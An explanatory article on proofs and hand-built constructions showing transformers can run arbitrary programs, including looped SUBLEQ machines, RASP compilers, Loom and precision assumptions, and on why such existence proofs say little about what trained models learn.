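# Transformers as universal computers, and what such proofs say about trained models

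## What is the difference between representing a program and learning it?

The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers that multiply and combine its inputs. A large model has billions of weights, and training usually sets them by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little, so that the network's output on example data comes closer to the right output. But people can also choose weights by hand, and theorists have done this to prove that a transformer can run any computer program.

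An expressivity result is a proof that some setting of a network's weights computes a given function, or that no setting does. A construction is a network whose weights a person or a compiler chose. A construction leaves two questions about trained models open. The first is learnability, which is whether a given training procedure, on given data, reaches weights that compute the function. The second is mechanism, which is what intermediate quantities the trained network computes and what causal steps link them to its output.

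### How a transformer computes

A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each position as carrying a running sum, called the residual stream, of the token's embedding and whatever each layer has added so far. A layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no processing itself. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

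The layers come in two kinds. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately and applies the same small network to every one of them. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it works like a lookup in a table where several entries can match to different degrees. For the position that needs information, the layer computes a query vector q. For every position j that might supply it, the layer computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The score sⱼ is the dot product of q and kⱼ (up to a scaling factor), which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

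aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The output is the weighted average Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

*Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) gives a construction small enough to follow by hand. The input is a list of key/value pairs followed by a target key, and the network has to output the target's value. The construction places the N symbols of the vocabulary at equal distances around a circle and represents each by its cosine and sine. The dot product of two such points is 1 if the symbols are the same and less than 1 otherwise. The query is the target's point, so the pair with the matching key gets the top score. The construction then uses "hard" attention, which gives all the weight to the top score. The target key also matches itself, so the weight splits evenly between two positions, and the construction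 doubles the values to compensate. It uses only four numbers per position.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the output token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers in every forward pass, whether the question is easy or hard. A model can get more steps by writing intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, and reading them back before it answers.

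### Turing machines and universality

Alan Turing devised his machine in 1936 as a minimal model of computation. It has an endless tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, a head that is over one cell at a time, and a state, which is one of a finite set of conditions. A fixed table of rules uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine what symbol to write, whether to move left or right, what state to enter next, and when to halt.

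One example is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. It can be written as parity(x₁…xₙ) = (x₁ + … + xₙ) mod 2, where "mod 2" is the remainder after division by two, so 0 means even and 1 means odd. A Turing machine for parity needs two working states, EVEN and ODD. It starts in EVEN and moves right along the string, switching state only when it reads a 1. It writes the answer at the first blank cell and halts.

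That machine does one job, but Turing also described a universal machine, which takes a description of any other machine's table on its tape, along with an input, and reproduces what that machine would do. A system is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough steps and memory. For transformers, the number of steps matters a great deal. According to *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025), a single pass can at best express algorithms in a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve, while a transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output can in theory express universal computation.

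### Three claims about one program

Let P be a program, and let f(θ, x) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. Someone who connects the network with P might mean any of three things.

1. Expressivity: some weights compute P on every input. There is a θ* such that f(θ*, x) = P(x) for every x.
2. Learnability: training procedure T, on data D, reaches weights that behave like P on a stated range of inputs R. If θ̂ = T(D), then f(θ̂, x) = P(x) for every x in R.
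3. Mechanism: the trained network's internal steps follow P. Under some fixed translation, the internal states of the network with weights θ̂ match the successive states of P for every x in R, and each state brings about the next one as it does in P.

Training usually starts from random weights, so a serious learnability claim also comes with a success rate over many runs.

A network that follows the steps of P without error and outputs the final result gives the same answers as P. The mechanism claim therefore implies the behaviour in the learnability claim, at least for the training run that produced the network. Learnability implies expressivity only if R contains every input, in which case the trained weights are an example of the θ* in the expressivity claim. If R contains only strings of up to 40 symbols, learnability implies only that some weights work on those strings.

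A transformer that can represent P may still fail to learn it. The θ* of an expressivity proof is one point in an enormous space of possible weights, and training can miss it for two separate reasons. The search may get stuck or end at worse weights. Or it may fit all the data in D but end at weights that compute something different from P on other inputs, because a finite set of examples fits many different functions.

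The second possibility is easy to overlook because some theorems seem to close the gap between representing a program and learning it. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can efficiently train deep networks whose number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. The theorem guarantees only that the network fits the training set. One of the paper's datasets is 50,000 random images with random labels, so there is no program P to find. In the terms used here, this is a learnability theorem with a very small R.

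More recent constructions tend to include a warning about learnability. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) sets the weights of a network (not a transformer) so that it applies if-then rules. It calls expressivity "a necessary but not sufficient condition for learnability" and supports this with an experiment in which gradient descent on synthetic rule sets ended at weights far from the constructed ones. Distance alone would prove little in a transformer because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can rotate all the matrices that touch the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. A more telling result of the rule experiment is that the learned parameters aligned with at most two of the conditions in a rule, even where the constructed weights would have picked out all of them. The paper suggests that training had spread the rules across many parameters.

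If an expressivity result shows that no weights compute P on every input, then no training procedure can find such weights. Hampe and colleagues' four-number construction exists when each key shares a position with its value, and small trained transformers did learn the lookup in that case, though they needed more than four numbers per position. When the value sits in the position after its key, a one-layer transformer has to grow roughly in proportion to the vocabulary (the product of its heads, embedding width and bits of precision must grow as N log N). The one-layer models they trained on this layout struggled even with small dictionaries, which a theorem about growth does not by itself explain.

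In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) found researchers treating evidence for one hypothesis about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, as evidence for another. The stronger hypothesis covers any weights that result from pretraining, while the weaker one is only that suitable weights exist. Several well-known papers support the weaker hypothesis with hand-built weights, and Shen and colleagues object that those papers offer no method for arriving at such weights by training.

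### Two ways to compute parity

Right answers don't establish which mechanism a network uses, because different procedures can give the same answers. Parity can be computed in at least two ways. One procedure, used by the EVEN/ODD Turing machine, starts with a bit set to 0 and flips it at every 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, the bit becomes 1, stays 1, and then becomes 0, so the answer is even. The other procedure adds up the symbols, gets 2, and takes the remainder after division by two, which is also 0. The procedures agree on every string, so if two networks ran them perfectly, no test of their answers could tell the networks apart.

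The flipping and counting procedures for parity differ internally. On the input 101, changing the flipping procedure's bit from 1 to 0 after the second symbol makes it end at 1, odd. The counting procedure has no such bit to change if it adds all the symbols at once. The two also suit different parts of a transformer. An attention head that gives equal weight to all positions outputs the average of the symbols, here 2/3, and a later layer that also has the length can recover the count, so the addition takes one parallel step. Finding the remainder after dividing by 2 is harder, because the answer alternates each time the count goes up by one. Flipping takes one sequential step per symbol, so it suits a chain of thought in which the model writes 1, 1, 0, and each new token depends only on the previous one and the next input symbol.

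The difference can also show up at longer lengths if a network runs one of the procedures imperfectly. For example, a network that stores the remainders as a table for counts from 0 to 40 is right on every string of up to 40 symbols but has no entry for a string of 41 ones. Saldyt and Kambhampati mention a similar real case involving ALTA, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. ALTA has a sequential parity program and a sum-and-remainder one, and the trained transformers in that work behaved like the sum-and-remainder program even though the sequential one is correct at all lengths.

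The two procedures are harder to tell apart if the counting network keeps a running total. On 1, 0, 1 the totals are 1, 1, 2, and their remainders after division by 2 are 1, 1, 0, the same bits that the flipping procedure carries. So a researcher who decoded 1, 1, 0 from a network's internal states would still not know which procedure it runs. This is why the mechanism claim has to include causation, and why tests of mechanism change internal states as well as decode them.

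Saldyt and Kambhampati distinguish a trained network's "effectiveness", or how well it performs, from its "faithfulness", or how closely its internals resemble the original algorithm. They work with graph neural networks, which are related to transformers but move information only along the edges of a graph. One of their algorithms, Bellman-Ford, finds shortest paths by keeping a running distance for each node. The standard network learns to give good answers, but it has no obvious place to add up those distances. They suspect that it either passes the edge lengths through its attention scores or does the addition in its output layers.

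### Older existence proofs

The difference between representing a function and learning it mattered for neural networks before transformers existed. In 1989 two papers proved versions of the universal approximation theorem, which says that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) wrote that "we have focused only on existence" and suspected that most problems would take astronomical numbers of units. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) made a stronger claim in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not determine. Their theorem covers every function from bit strings of a fixed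 length to a single bit, including parity, but it gives a separate network for each length, whereas a single program can handle all lengths.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, set the precedent for a single network that handles inputs of any length. They proved that a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back in at every step, can simulate a universal Turing machine with a fixed number of units. The network stores unlimited memory in the digits of a number. A stack of s items becomes the binary fraction 0.11…1 with s ones. To push an item, the network replaces the fraction q with q/2 + 1/2, and to pop one, with 2q − 1. A later version, *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992), used 1,058 units and a running time proportional to that of the simulated machine. The proof supplies every weight in these networks.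 In its first paragraph, the 1991 paper sets aside whether training could find them, "ignoring issues of training and practicality of implementation".

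## How do you build a transformer that runs any program?

Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network kept its memory in the digits of a few numbers. A transformer has more room because each position in its input has its own vector. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) used those vectors as the memory cells of a small computer. They chose every weight by hand, put the program and its data in the input, and fed the network's output back in as its next input. A transformer run this way is called a looped transformer. In their design, each pass through the layers carries out one instruction.

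### A computer with a single instruction

The one instruction is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It has three addresses, a, b and c:

mem[b] ← mem[b] − mem[a]
if mem[b] ≤ 0, go to instruction c; otherwise go to the next instruction

Programs can build other operations from SUBLEQ's single instruction. Subtracting a cell from itself gives 0, so the instruction always jumps, and subtracting the negative of a number adds it. Mavaddat and Parhami showed in 1988 that a single instruction can be enough to express any program, and a machine that runs SUBLEQ is Turing-complete if its memory is unlimited.

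The input is a grid of numbers with one column per position, divided into three parts. Memory columns hold integers, command columns hold instructions, and the network uses the scratchpad to work on the data the current instruction needs. The scratchpad also holds the program counter, the address of the instruction to run. Each integer is written in binary as N numbers in its column, with −1 for 0 and +1 for 1.

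Every column outside the working column carries its own number as an address, written in the same binary code of −1s and +1s. An address stored in one column can therefore point to another, and an instruction is three such addresses stacked on top of each other.

In a small example, the input has 16 columns, numbered 0 to 15, so an address has four bits. Column 0 is the scratchpad, columns 1 to 7 are memory and columns 8 to 15 hold commands. Cell A is column 6 and contains 3, and cell B is column 7 and contains 5. Columns 8 and 9 both hold the instruction SUBLEQ(6, 7, 12), so the program subtracts A from B twice and jumps to column 12 as soon as the result is zero or less.

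### How attention reads an address

At the start the program counter is 8, or 1000 in binary, which the network stores as (+1, −1, −1, −1). Its dot product with column 8's code is 4. Column 9's code, 1001, differs in one bit and gives 2. Column 7's code, 0111, differs in every bit and gives −4. With n columns, each code has log₂n bits, so its dot product with itself is log₂n and its dot product with any other code is smaller.

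Softmax would still give the wrong columns some weight, so the construction multiplies the scores before applying softmax. Giannou and colleagues prove that a multiplier of log(n³/ε) keeps the error below ε. For 1,024 columns and an error of 1%, the multiplier is about 25.

There is one complication. The same matrix produces the queries and the keys, so the scratchpad column matches itself exactly as well as it matches column 8. The weight splits evenly between the two, as it did in Hampe and colleagues' dictionary lookup, and the head outputs the average of the scratchpad's old content and the content of column 8. The feed-forward layer then recovers what the network was looking for:

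2 × (old + found)/2 − old = found

The match also works in the other direction, so column 8 receives the same average. To stop it from changing, each column has a bit β that is 1 in the scratchpad and 0 elsewhere. Feed-forward layers in this design use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If y is the change the scratchpad needs, the layer adds

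ReLU(y − K(1 − β)) − ReLU(−y − K(1 − β))

where K is a large constant. In the scratchpad, β = 1 and the expression equals y. Anywhere else, K pushes both terms below zero and nothing happens. Writing to memory uses the same attention pattern with the switch reversed, so that the memory column changes and the scratchpad stays as it was. A read or a write takes one layer.

### Running the example

After fetching the instruction, the network reads mem[A] and mem[B] at the same time, which is why it needs two heads. It subtracts in two's complement, as ordinary processors do. It flips every bit of mem[A], adds 1 to get −mem[A], and adds that to mem[B]. With four-bit integers, the two passes go like this.

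| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter | 8 | 9 |
| mem[A] | 0011 (3) | 0011 (3) |
| mem[B] | 0101 (5) | 0010 (2) |
| −mem[A] | 1101 (−3) | 1101 (−3) |
| New mem[B] | 0010 (2) | 1111 (−1) |
| Flag | 0 | 1 |
| Next program counter | 9 | 12 |

The flag is 1 if the result is zero or negative. In two's complement a negative number has a leading 1, and zero has no 1s at all, so two ReLU terms are enough. If b₁ to b_N are the bits of the result as −1s and +1s, with b_N the leading one, then

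flag = ReLU(b_N) + ReLU(1 − N − Σbᵢ)

(The paper has 1 + N in the second term. This must be a slip, since it would set the flag for ordinary positive numbers too.) For 1111, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. For 0010, both are 0.

Another feed-forward layer has meanwhile added 1 to the program counter, so there are two candidate addresses, p₊₁ for the next line and p_c for the jump. The network picks one with

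p_next = 2·ReLU(p₊₁ − flag) + 2·ReLU(p_c − (1 − flag)) − 1

applied to each bit. When the flag is 1, the first term is zero whatever p₊₁ is, and the rest gives back p_c exactly. When the flag is 0, the roles swap.

Softmax leaves small errors in the stored bits, which could add up over thousands of passes. Another layer rounds every entry back to exactly −1, 0 or 1, which works as long as the error is below one half. To halt, a program ends with an instruction that subtracts a cell containing 0 from a cell containing −1 and gives its own address as the jump target. The result is always −1, so the machine repeats this instruction forever without changing its memory.

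The whole computer takes nine layers and two heads, however long the program is. A program that takes more steps needs more passes through the same layers. Without this loop, the network would have to get bigger with every line of code. The width grows slowly with the number of columns, n. Each column has 8·log₂n + 3N + 1 numbers, so doubling n adds eight numbers to each column.

Giannou and colleagues also built a more flexible machine, FLEQ, which replaces subtraction with a choice from a fixed set of functions, such as matrix multiplication. It needs nine layers plus the number of layers that the deepest of those functions requires. They used it to write 13-layer transformers that invert matrices or train a small neural network stored in the input.

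### RASP and its compilers

The SUBLEQ machine's weights implement a general-purpose computer, which reads its program from the input. One can also put the program into the weights, with a separate network for each program. The usual starting point is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), introduced by Weiss and colleagues in 2021. The blog post *Thinking Like Transformers*, named after their work, rebuilds RASP in Python and presents it as a discrete version of what transformers compute.

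A RASP variable has one value at every position. The operation *select* compares positions and records, for each one, which others meet a condition. *Aggregate* averages a variable over the positions that *select* picked out. Together they do the job of an attention head. Elementwise operations, such as multiplying two variables, treat each position separately and correspond to a feed-forward layer. Here is parity in four lines, where x is the input and index counts positions from 0:

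```
upto   = select(index, index, <=)
share  = aggregate(upto, x)
ones   = share * (index + 1)
parity = ones mod 2
```

The first line makes every position select itself and everything before it. On the input 1, 0, 1, the share of ones up to each position is 1, 1/2, 2/3. Multiplying these shares by 1, 2, 3 gives the running totals from the previous section, and the last position holds the answer.

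Lindner and colleagues' compiler Tracr (2023) turns programs in a large subset of RASP into weights. It gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream so that they don't overwrite each other. For the first two lines, it sets the query and key matrices of one head so that a pair of positions scores high if the condition holds and low otherwise. Softmax then spreads the weight evenly over the selected positions, and the value matrix copies x into the coordinates for *share*. The last two lines become feed-forward layers, which work like tables from possible inputs to outputs. The compiler places each operation in a later layer than the ones it depends on. Building the tables requires knowing the possible values, and therefore the maximum input length, in advance.

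The resulting network implements one program, and Giannou and colleagues point out that such networks typically grow with the program's size. RASP also has no loop that runs until a task is finished, and it is unclear whether the language is Turing-complete.

The two parity programs in the previous section come from ALTA, a compiler that adds loops. It compiles programs to a Universal Transformer, in which every layer has the same weights, so each pass through a layer repeats the same operations. An ALTA program defines the variables at each position, which of them the attention heads match, and a set of rules for updating them. The compiler turns the rules into feed-forward weights. Loops make the flipping procedure for parity possible. On each pass, one more position takes the bit from the position before it and flips that bit if its own symbol is a 1. A string twice as long needs about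 twice as many passes but no new weights.

### Loom: 22 instructions in eight layers

SUBLEQ is universal, but real programs are tedious to write in it and slow to run, because even copying a number takes several subtractions. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) keeps the looped design but provides 22 instructions, including jumps, swaps and reads through a pointer. It uses eight layers, compared with nine in the SUBLEQ machine by Giannou and colleagues' count, or ten by Turkcan's.

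The extra instructions add so little to the machine because they all use the same subtraction. For each instruction, the second layer prepares two numbers whose difference is the right result. To add 1, for example, it sets up a subtraction of −1. The rest of the machine can then do the same thing for every instruction.

Loom also subtracts in one layer where the older design used three. The trick is that for any whole number t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 if t is zero or more and 0 if it is negative, so a pair of ReLU units can answer a yes-or-no question about a number. To find one bit of a difference, Loom looks only at the digits from that place down. In 5 − 3, or 0101 − 0011, the last two digits give 01 − 11, which is 1 − 3 = −2. Call this partial difference D, and call the value of the place P, here 2. The bit is then

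[D ≥ −P] + [D ≤ −1] + [D ≥ P] − 1

where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With D = −2 that comes to 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, which is right, since 5 − 3 is 0010. Three conditions take six ReLU units per bit, and all the bits come out at once. Turkcan proves the formula for integers of any size and also checked it on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit inputs.

Loom's default version has 4.7 million parameters and room for 928 instructions. A compiler translates a subset of the language C into Loom's instructions, and Turkcan used it to run a playable Snake game (210 instructions) and a Sudoku solver (284). The solver had needed 1,085 instructions before Turkcan added one that writes to an address held in memory, so the choice of instruction set can greatly change a program's length, even among sets that are all universal.

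Training played no part in any of this. Turkcan derived all the weights analytically, and the same weights run every program.

### Memory in a transcript

Looped machines overwrite their memory columns, and every column can read every other. A language model can do neither, because it only appends tokens and no token can attend to later ones. To run a program on a language model, a construction has to record each memory change in new tokens and find the latest change to a location when the program reads it.

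*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives a construction of this kind. After each instruction, the transformer writes a block for every address that changed, including the one that holds the program counter. Each block contains a marker, the address and its new value. To read an address, the transformer attends to the rightmost block for that address and ignores older values, which remain in the transcript. If addresses and values have w bits each and an instruction changes K addresses, the record takes 2Kw + 3K + 1 tokens. For eight-bit words and two changes (the result and the program counter), that is 39 tokens. Multiplication, division and remainders take more tokens, on the order of w², because the transformer computes them in w rounds.

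Percepta, an AI company, published a much faster machine in March 2026. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which compilers can translate C and C++. The transformer reads a program as tokens and writes out a record of running it. To add 3 and 5, the program puts 3 and then 5 on a stack, adds them and outputs the result. The record shows 3, 5 and 8, each with a note of whether the stack grew or shrank, and then the output. No instruction takes more than five tokens. The network is tiny compared with most language models, with seven layers and vectors of 36 numbers. It splits each vector among 18 attention heads, so each key and query has only two numbers.

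Two numbers are enough to look up an address. Suppose a value stored at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a step that needs address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is

(i, 1) · (2j, −j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The term i² is the same for every key, and (i − j)² is zero only when j = i. So the right address gets the highest score, and every other whole-number address scores at least 1 less. For i = 3, addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. (A circulating copy of the post gives the key as (2j, j²). The minus sign has to be there, because otherwise larger addresses would win.)

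Two values written to the same address at different times have the same key, so the head averages them. The memory therefore also needs a way to select the newer one. One option is to add a bonus to the second number of the key. The bonus is larger for later writes, so the head selects the newest value at the address, but it always stays below 1, which is too small to make the head select a value from a wrong address.

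The heads can also keep running totals as the RASP program does, using equal keys so that every entry gets the same weight. In the example, the stack grows twice and shrinks once, so the changes are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the number of changes, 3, gives 1, the number of items left on the stack.

Short keys also make the machine fast. Attention normally compares each new token's query with every earlier key, so the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the transcript. Two-dimensional keys are points in a plane, and the highest-scoring key is the one farthest in the direction of the query. That point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Software can search a hull in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of points. Tzamos reports generating more than 30,000 tokens a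 second on an ordinary processor and solving a notoriously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. This shortcut works when each head takes only the top-scoring key, as the heads in this machine do. Ordinary softmax gives every key some weight, so it would need an approximation.

### Did Percepta compile or train its interpreter?

Accounts differ on how Percepta's machine got its weights. The project page for *Loom* lists them as "Constructed or trained, unspecified", while *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, an independent replication from austegard.com, treats the interpreter as compiled. The confusion probably started with the original post, where Tzamos writes that "the model learns an interpreter" and in the next sentence refers to "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights".

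Percepta describes transformer-vm, its repository for the machine, with the words "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". That description and the post's remark about machinery for generating the weights suggest that "learns" is loose wording and that the interpreter was constructed, not trained. Its perfect Sudoku scores are therefore not evidence that training can find such an interpreter. They follow from the design, because a correct interpreter running a correct Sudoku program produces correct answers.

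### Compiling programs into language models

The machines described so far are standalone networks that cannot handle language. In 2026 several developers began to insert constructions into pretrained language models, which is harder because those models break assumptions that the older compilers make. Sah (2026) points out in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that RASP and Tracr assume nothing rescales the residual stream. Current models normalise it before each layer, multiplying all its numbers by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so a stored 3 could arrive as 0.1 or as 20.

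Sah solves this by storing a reference number r next to each value x. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor λ, so their ratio x/r doesn't change. The feed-forward layers in these models can't divide directly, so Sah approximates the division by adding up the outputs of many units. The units' scales are spaced exponentially, from very small to very large, so that some of them suit whatever value λ takes.

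Sah added new coordinates to the residual stream of two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and used them to build in circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication. The modified models scored 99.17% and 100% on 1,200 six-digit problems. When Sah instead fine-tuned the original models on 12,800 arithmetic examples, they scored 42.2% and 61.7%. So weights for near-perfect arithmetic exist in a slightly widened version of each model. The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps, though, and adjusted a small set of added weights within the original width, so the comparison is weak evidence about what longer training could do.

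*LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) reports that a project called Qwenputer compiled a 32-bit processor into extra layers of the language model Qwen3.5-4B. A follow-up, QwenPU, used that processor to run a second, very small language model as a C program. It works, but the large model has to produce about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story the small model writes.

Chawla and Dhiman cut this to one token per character by compiling the small model's own calculations into layers and leaving out the processor. Their host model's number format cannot represent every whole number exactly outside the range −256 to 256. They therefore trained a story generator with whole-number weights and neurons that are either on or off, so that its calculations would fit, and then compiled it into the host model. The generator predicts text less well than the model that QwenPU runs (1.145 bits per character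 against 0.894, where lower is better).

Giannou and colleagues thought it conceivable that trained models such as GPT-3 use internal subroutines similar to those in their constructions. But they advised caution, because the way they design these constructions "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

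## What do the Turing-completeness proofs assume?

A Turing machine has an endless tape, so a proof that transformers are Turing-complete has to cover inputs and running times of any length. A network with fixed weights can handle these only if something else about it grows. In some proofs the numbers inside the network gain digits as the run gets longer. In others the position codes change with the length of the input, or the network gets deeper. Most of the proofs also rely on hard attention, which attends only to the top score, while real models use softmax. A recent paper makes stricter assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion.

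### One written step per machine step

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave the first proof that transformers are Turing-complete. Its transformer has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes one vector per step and reads back everything it has written. Each vector records the state the Turing machine enters at that step, the symbol it writes, and the direction its head moves. The transformer uses this record to work out the contents of the one tape cell it needs, instead of storing the tape.

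Suppose the head starts at cell 0, moves right three times to cell 3, and then moves left once, back to cell 2. The decoder has to determine what that cell contains.

1. One attention layer finds the cell in the same way that Percepta's machine counts the items on its stack. With +1 for right and −1 for left, the average move is 2/4, and multiplying by the 4 moves gives cell 2.
2. Another attention layer finds the latest earlier step at which the head was on cell 2 and copies the symbol it wrote there. If there was no such step, the cell still has its original symbol, which comes from the encoder.
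3. A feed-forward layer looks up the rule for the current state and symbol, and the decoder writes the next vector.

The construction has one encoder layer and three decoder layers. Each vector has 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 numbers, where |Q| is the number of states in the Turing machine and |Σ| is the number of symbols. This size doesn't depend on the length of the input. For a machine with three states and three symbols, each vector has 29 numbers.

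The required precision grows with the length of the run. After a thousand steps, the averages for two neighbouring cells differ by only 1/1,000, and after a million steps by 1/1,000,000, so the network needs more digits to tell them apart. The position codes include the position i, 1/i and 1/i². Hard attention also matters because softmax would blur scores this close together.

Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, proved Turing-completeness more directly by showing that a transformer can simulate a recurrent network. Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved that recurrent networks are Turing-complete. But the transformer then also has to store a stack in the digits of a fraction, so a stack of a thousand items needs a number with a thousand binary digits. Pérez and colleagues' method needs only a few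 dozen digits for a thousand steps.

Both of these designs have an encoder, which most current language models lack. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for a decoder alone. They also allowed for layer normalisation, which rescales vectors and so prevents a network from storing an ever-growing number such as i. Their solution, the layer-norm hash, makes use of the rescaling. If the head is at cell 2 after 4 steps, attention can produce the pair (2/4, 1/4). If it is at cell 2 after 10 steps, the pair is (2/10, 1/10). Both point in the direction (2, 1), so normalisation turns them into the same vector, and the network can match them with a dot product. (Sah's arithmetic circuits rely on the same fact when they store a reference number next to each value.)

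Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder takes one decoding step for each step of the Turing machine it simulates, then one for each symbol of the answer. The theorem covers machines whose running time is at most polynomial in the input length. The decoder still uses hard attention, and the number of digits of precision it needs grows with the logarithm of the running time.

### From one forward pass to many

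Without the written steps, transformers are much weaker, and the usual way to describe how much weaker is to compare them with circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and it takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a circuit for every length n. The class TC⁰ contains the problems for which these circuits can meet three conditions:

- The depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, stays the same as n grows.
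- The number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

Parity is in TC⁰. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether a string has at least k ones, for any k. A three-symbol string has an odd number of ones if it has at least one but not at least two, or if it has three. Longer strings need more of these tests, but a circuit can run them all in parallel, so its depth doesn't change.

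Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier paper, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), proved that a single forward pass can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ if the number of layers is fixed and the precision grows at most logarithmically with input length. Roughly, this is because constant-depth circuits can do all the arithmetic in one layer, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth constant.

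Finding the final order of five objects after a list of rearrangements probably can't be done in constant depth, which would put the problem outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved this. There are only 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states and no tape can solve the problem by updating the order after each rearrangement. The problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class whose circuits use two-input gates and have a depth that can grow in proportion to log n. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be the same class, constant depth would be enough.

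Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much a chain of thought adds, depending on its length:

- With about log n written tokens, it adds little. The transformer can still solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory.
- With a number of tokens proportional to n, it can recognise every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. It can track the five objects, for example, by writing down the current order after each rearrangement. This is a real gain only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.
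- With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

The last result combines two facts. The simulation shows that t written steps are enough to run a Turing machine for t steps. An ordinary computer can also run the transformer for t tokens in time polynomial in t and n, so a transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can only solve problems in P.

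### Constant precision and softmax

*Big Bird* (2020), a paper on transformers with sparse attention, treats unlimited precision as necessary for Turing-completeness, since without it a transformer would be a finite-state machine. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved Turing-completeness with a constant number of weights and constant precision by simulating a Post machine, which has a queue where a Turing machine has a tape. At each step, the machine takes a symbol from the front of the queue and adds one at the back.

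Queues suit transcripts well because new tokens always go at the end. If the queue has length s, its front is the token s places back. So the network needs just one layer and one head, which always attends to the token at that distance. The query and key matrices produce the same constants at every position, so the position code alone determines where the head attends.

The machine is slow, because moving a simulated tape head one cell to the left can require cycling through the whole queue. It also needs s to be large enough for all the memory the computation uses, which usually grows with the input. Li and Wang point out that longer inputs require a different position code but no other change. Their design can't avoid this change, because if s were fixed, the next token would depend on at most s earlier ones, and the network would be a finite-state machine again.

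Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, came closer to real models by using softmax and rounding. They began with a hard-attention network whose residual stream contains only −1, 0 and 1. Switching to softmax changes the attention weights by at most

2n·e^(−β)

in total, where n is the number of tokens and β is the gap between the top score and the next one down. For a million tokens and an error of 0.01, a gap of about 19 is enough. Multiplying the queries and keys by c makes the gap c² times as large. In their network the dot products are whole numbers, so the gap starts at a reasonable size and c can stay small. In older constructions such as Merrill and Sabharwal's, the gap shrinks as the text gets longer, and c would have to become unrealistically large. Extra feed-forward layers then move any value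 within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number.

A network that holds only these three values can't average the moves, because it can't store 2/4. Instead, it writes the head's position in binary every so often and adds the moves since then, one layer at a time. Finding the latest symbol in a cell takes a binary search over several layers. The depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps, so there is a different network for each maximum. If the model can also write a summary and continue from that alone, its size depends on the memory the program needs, not its running time. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The same kind of rounding can break older constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits.

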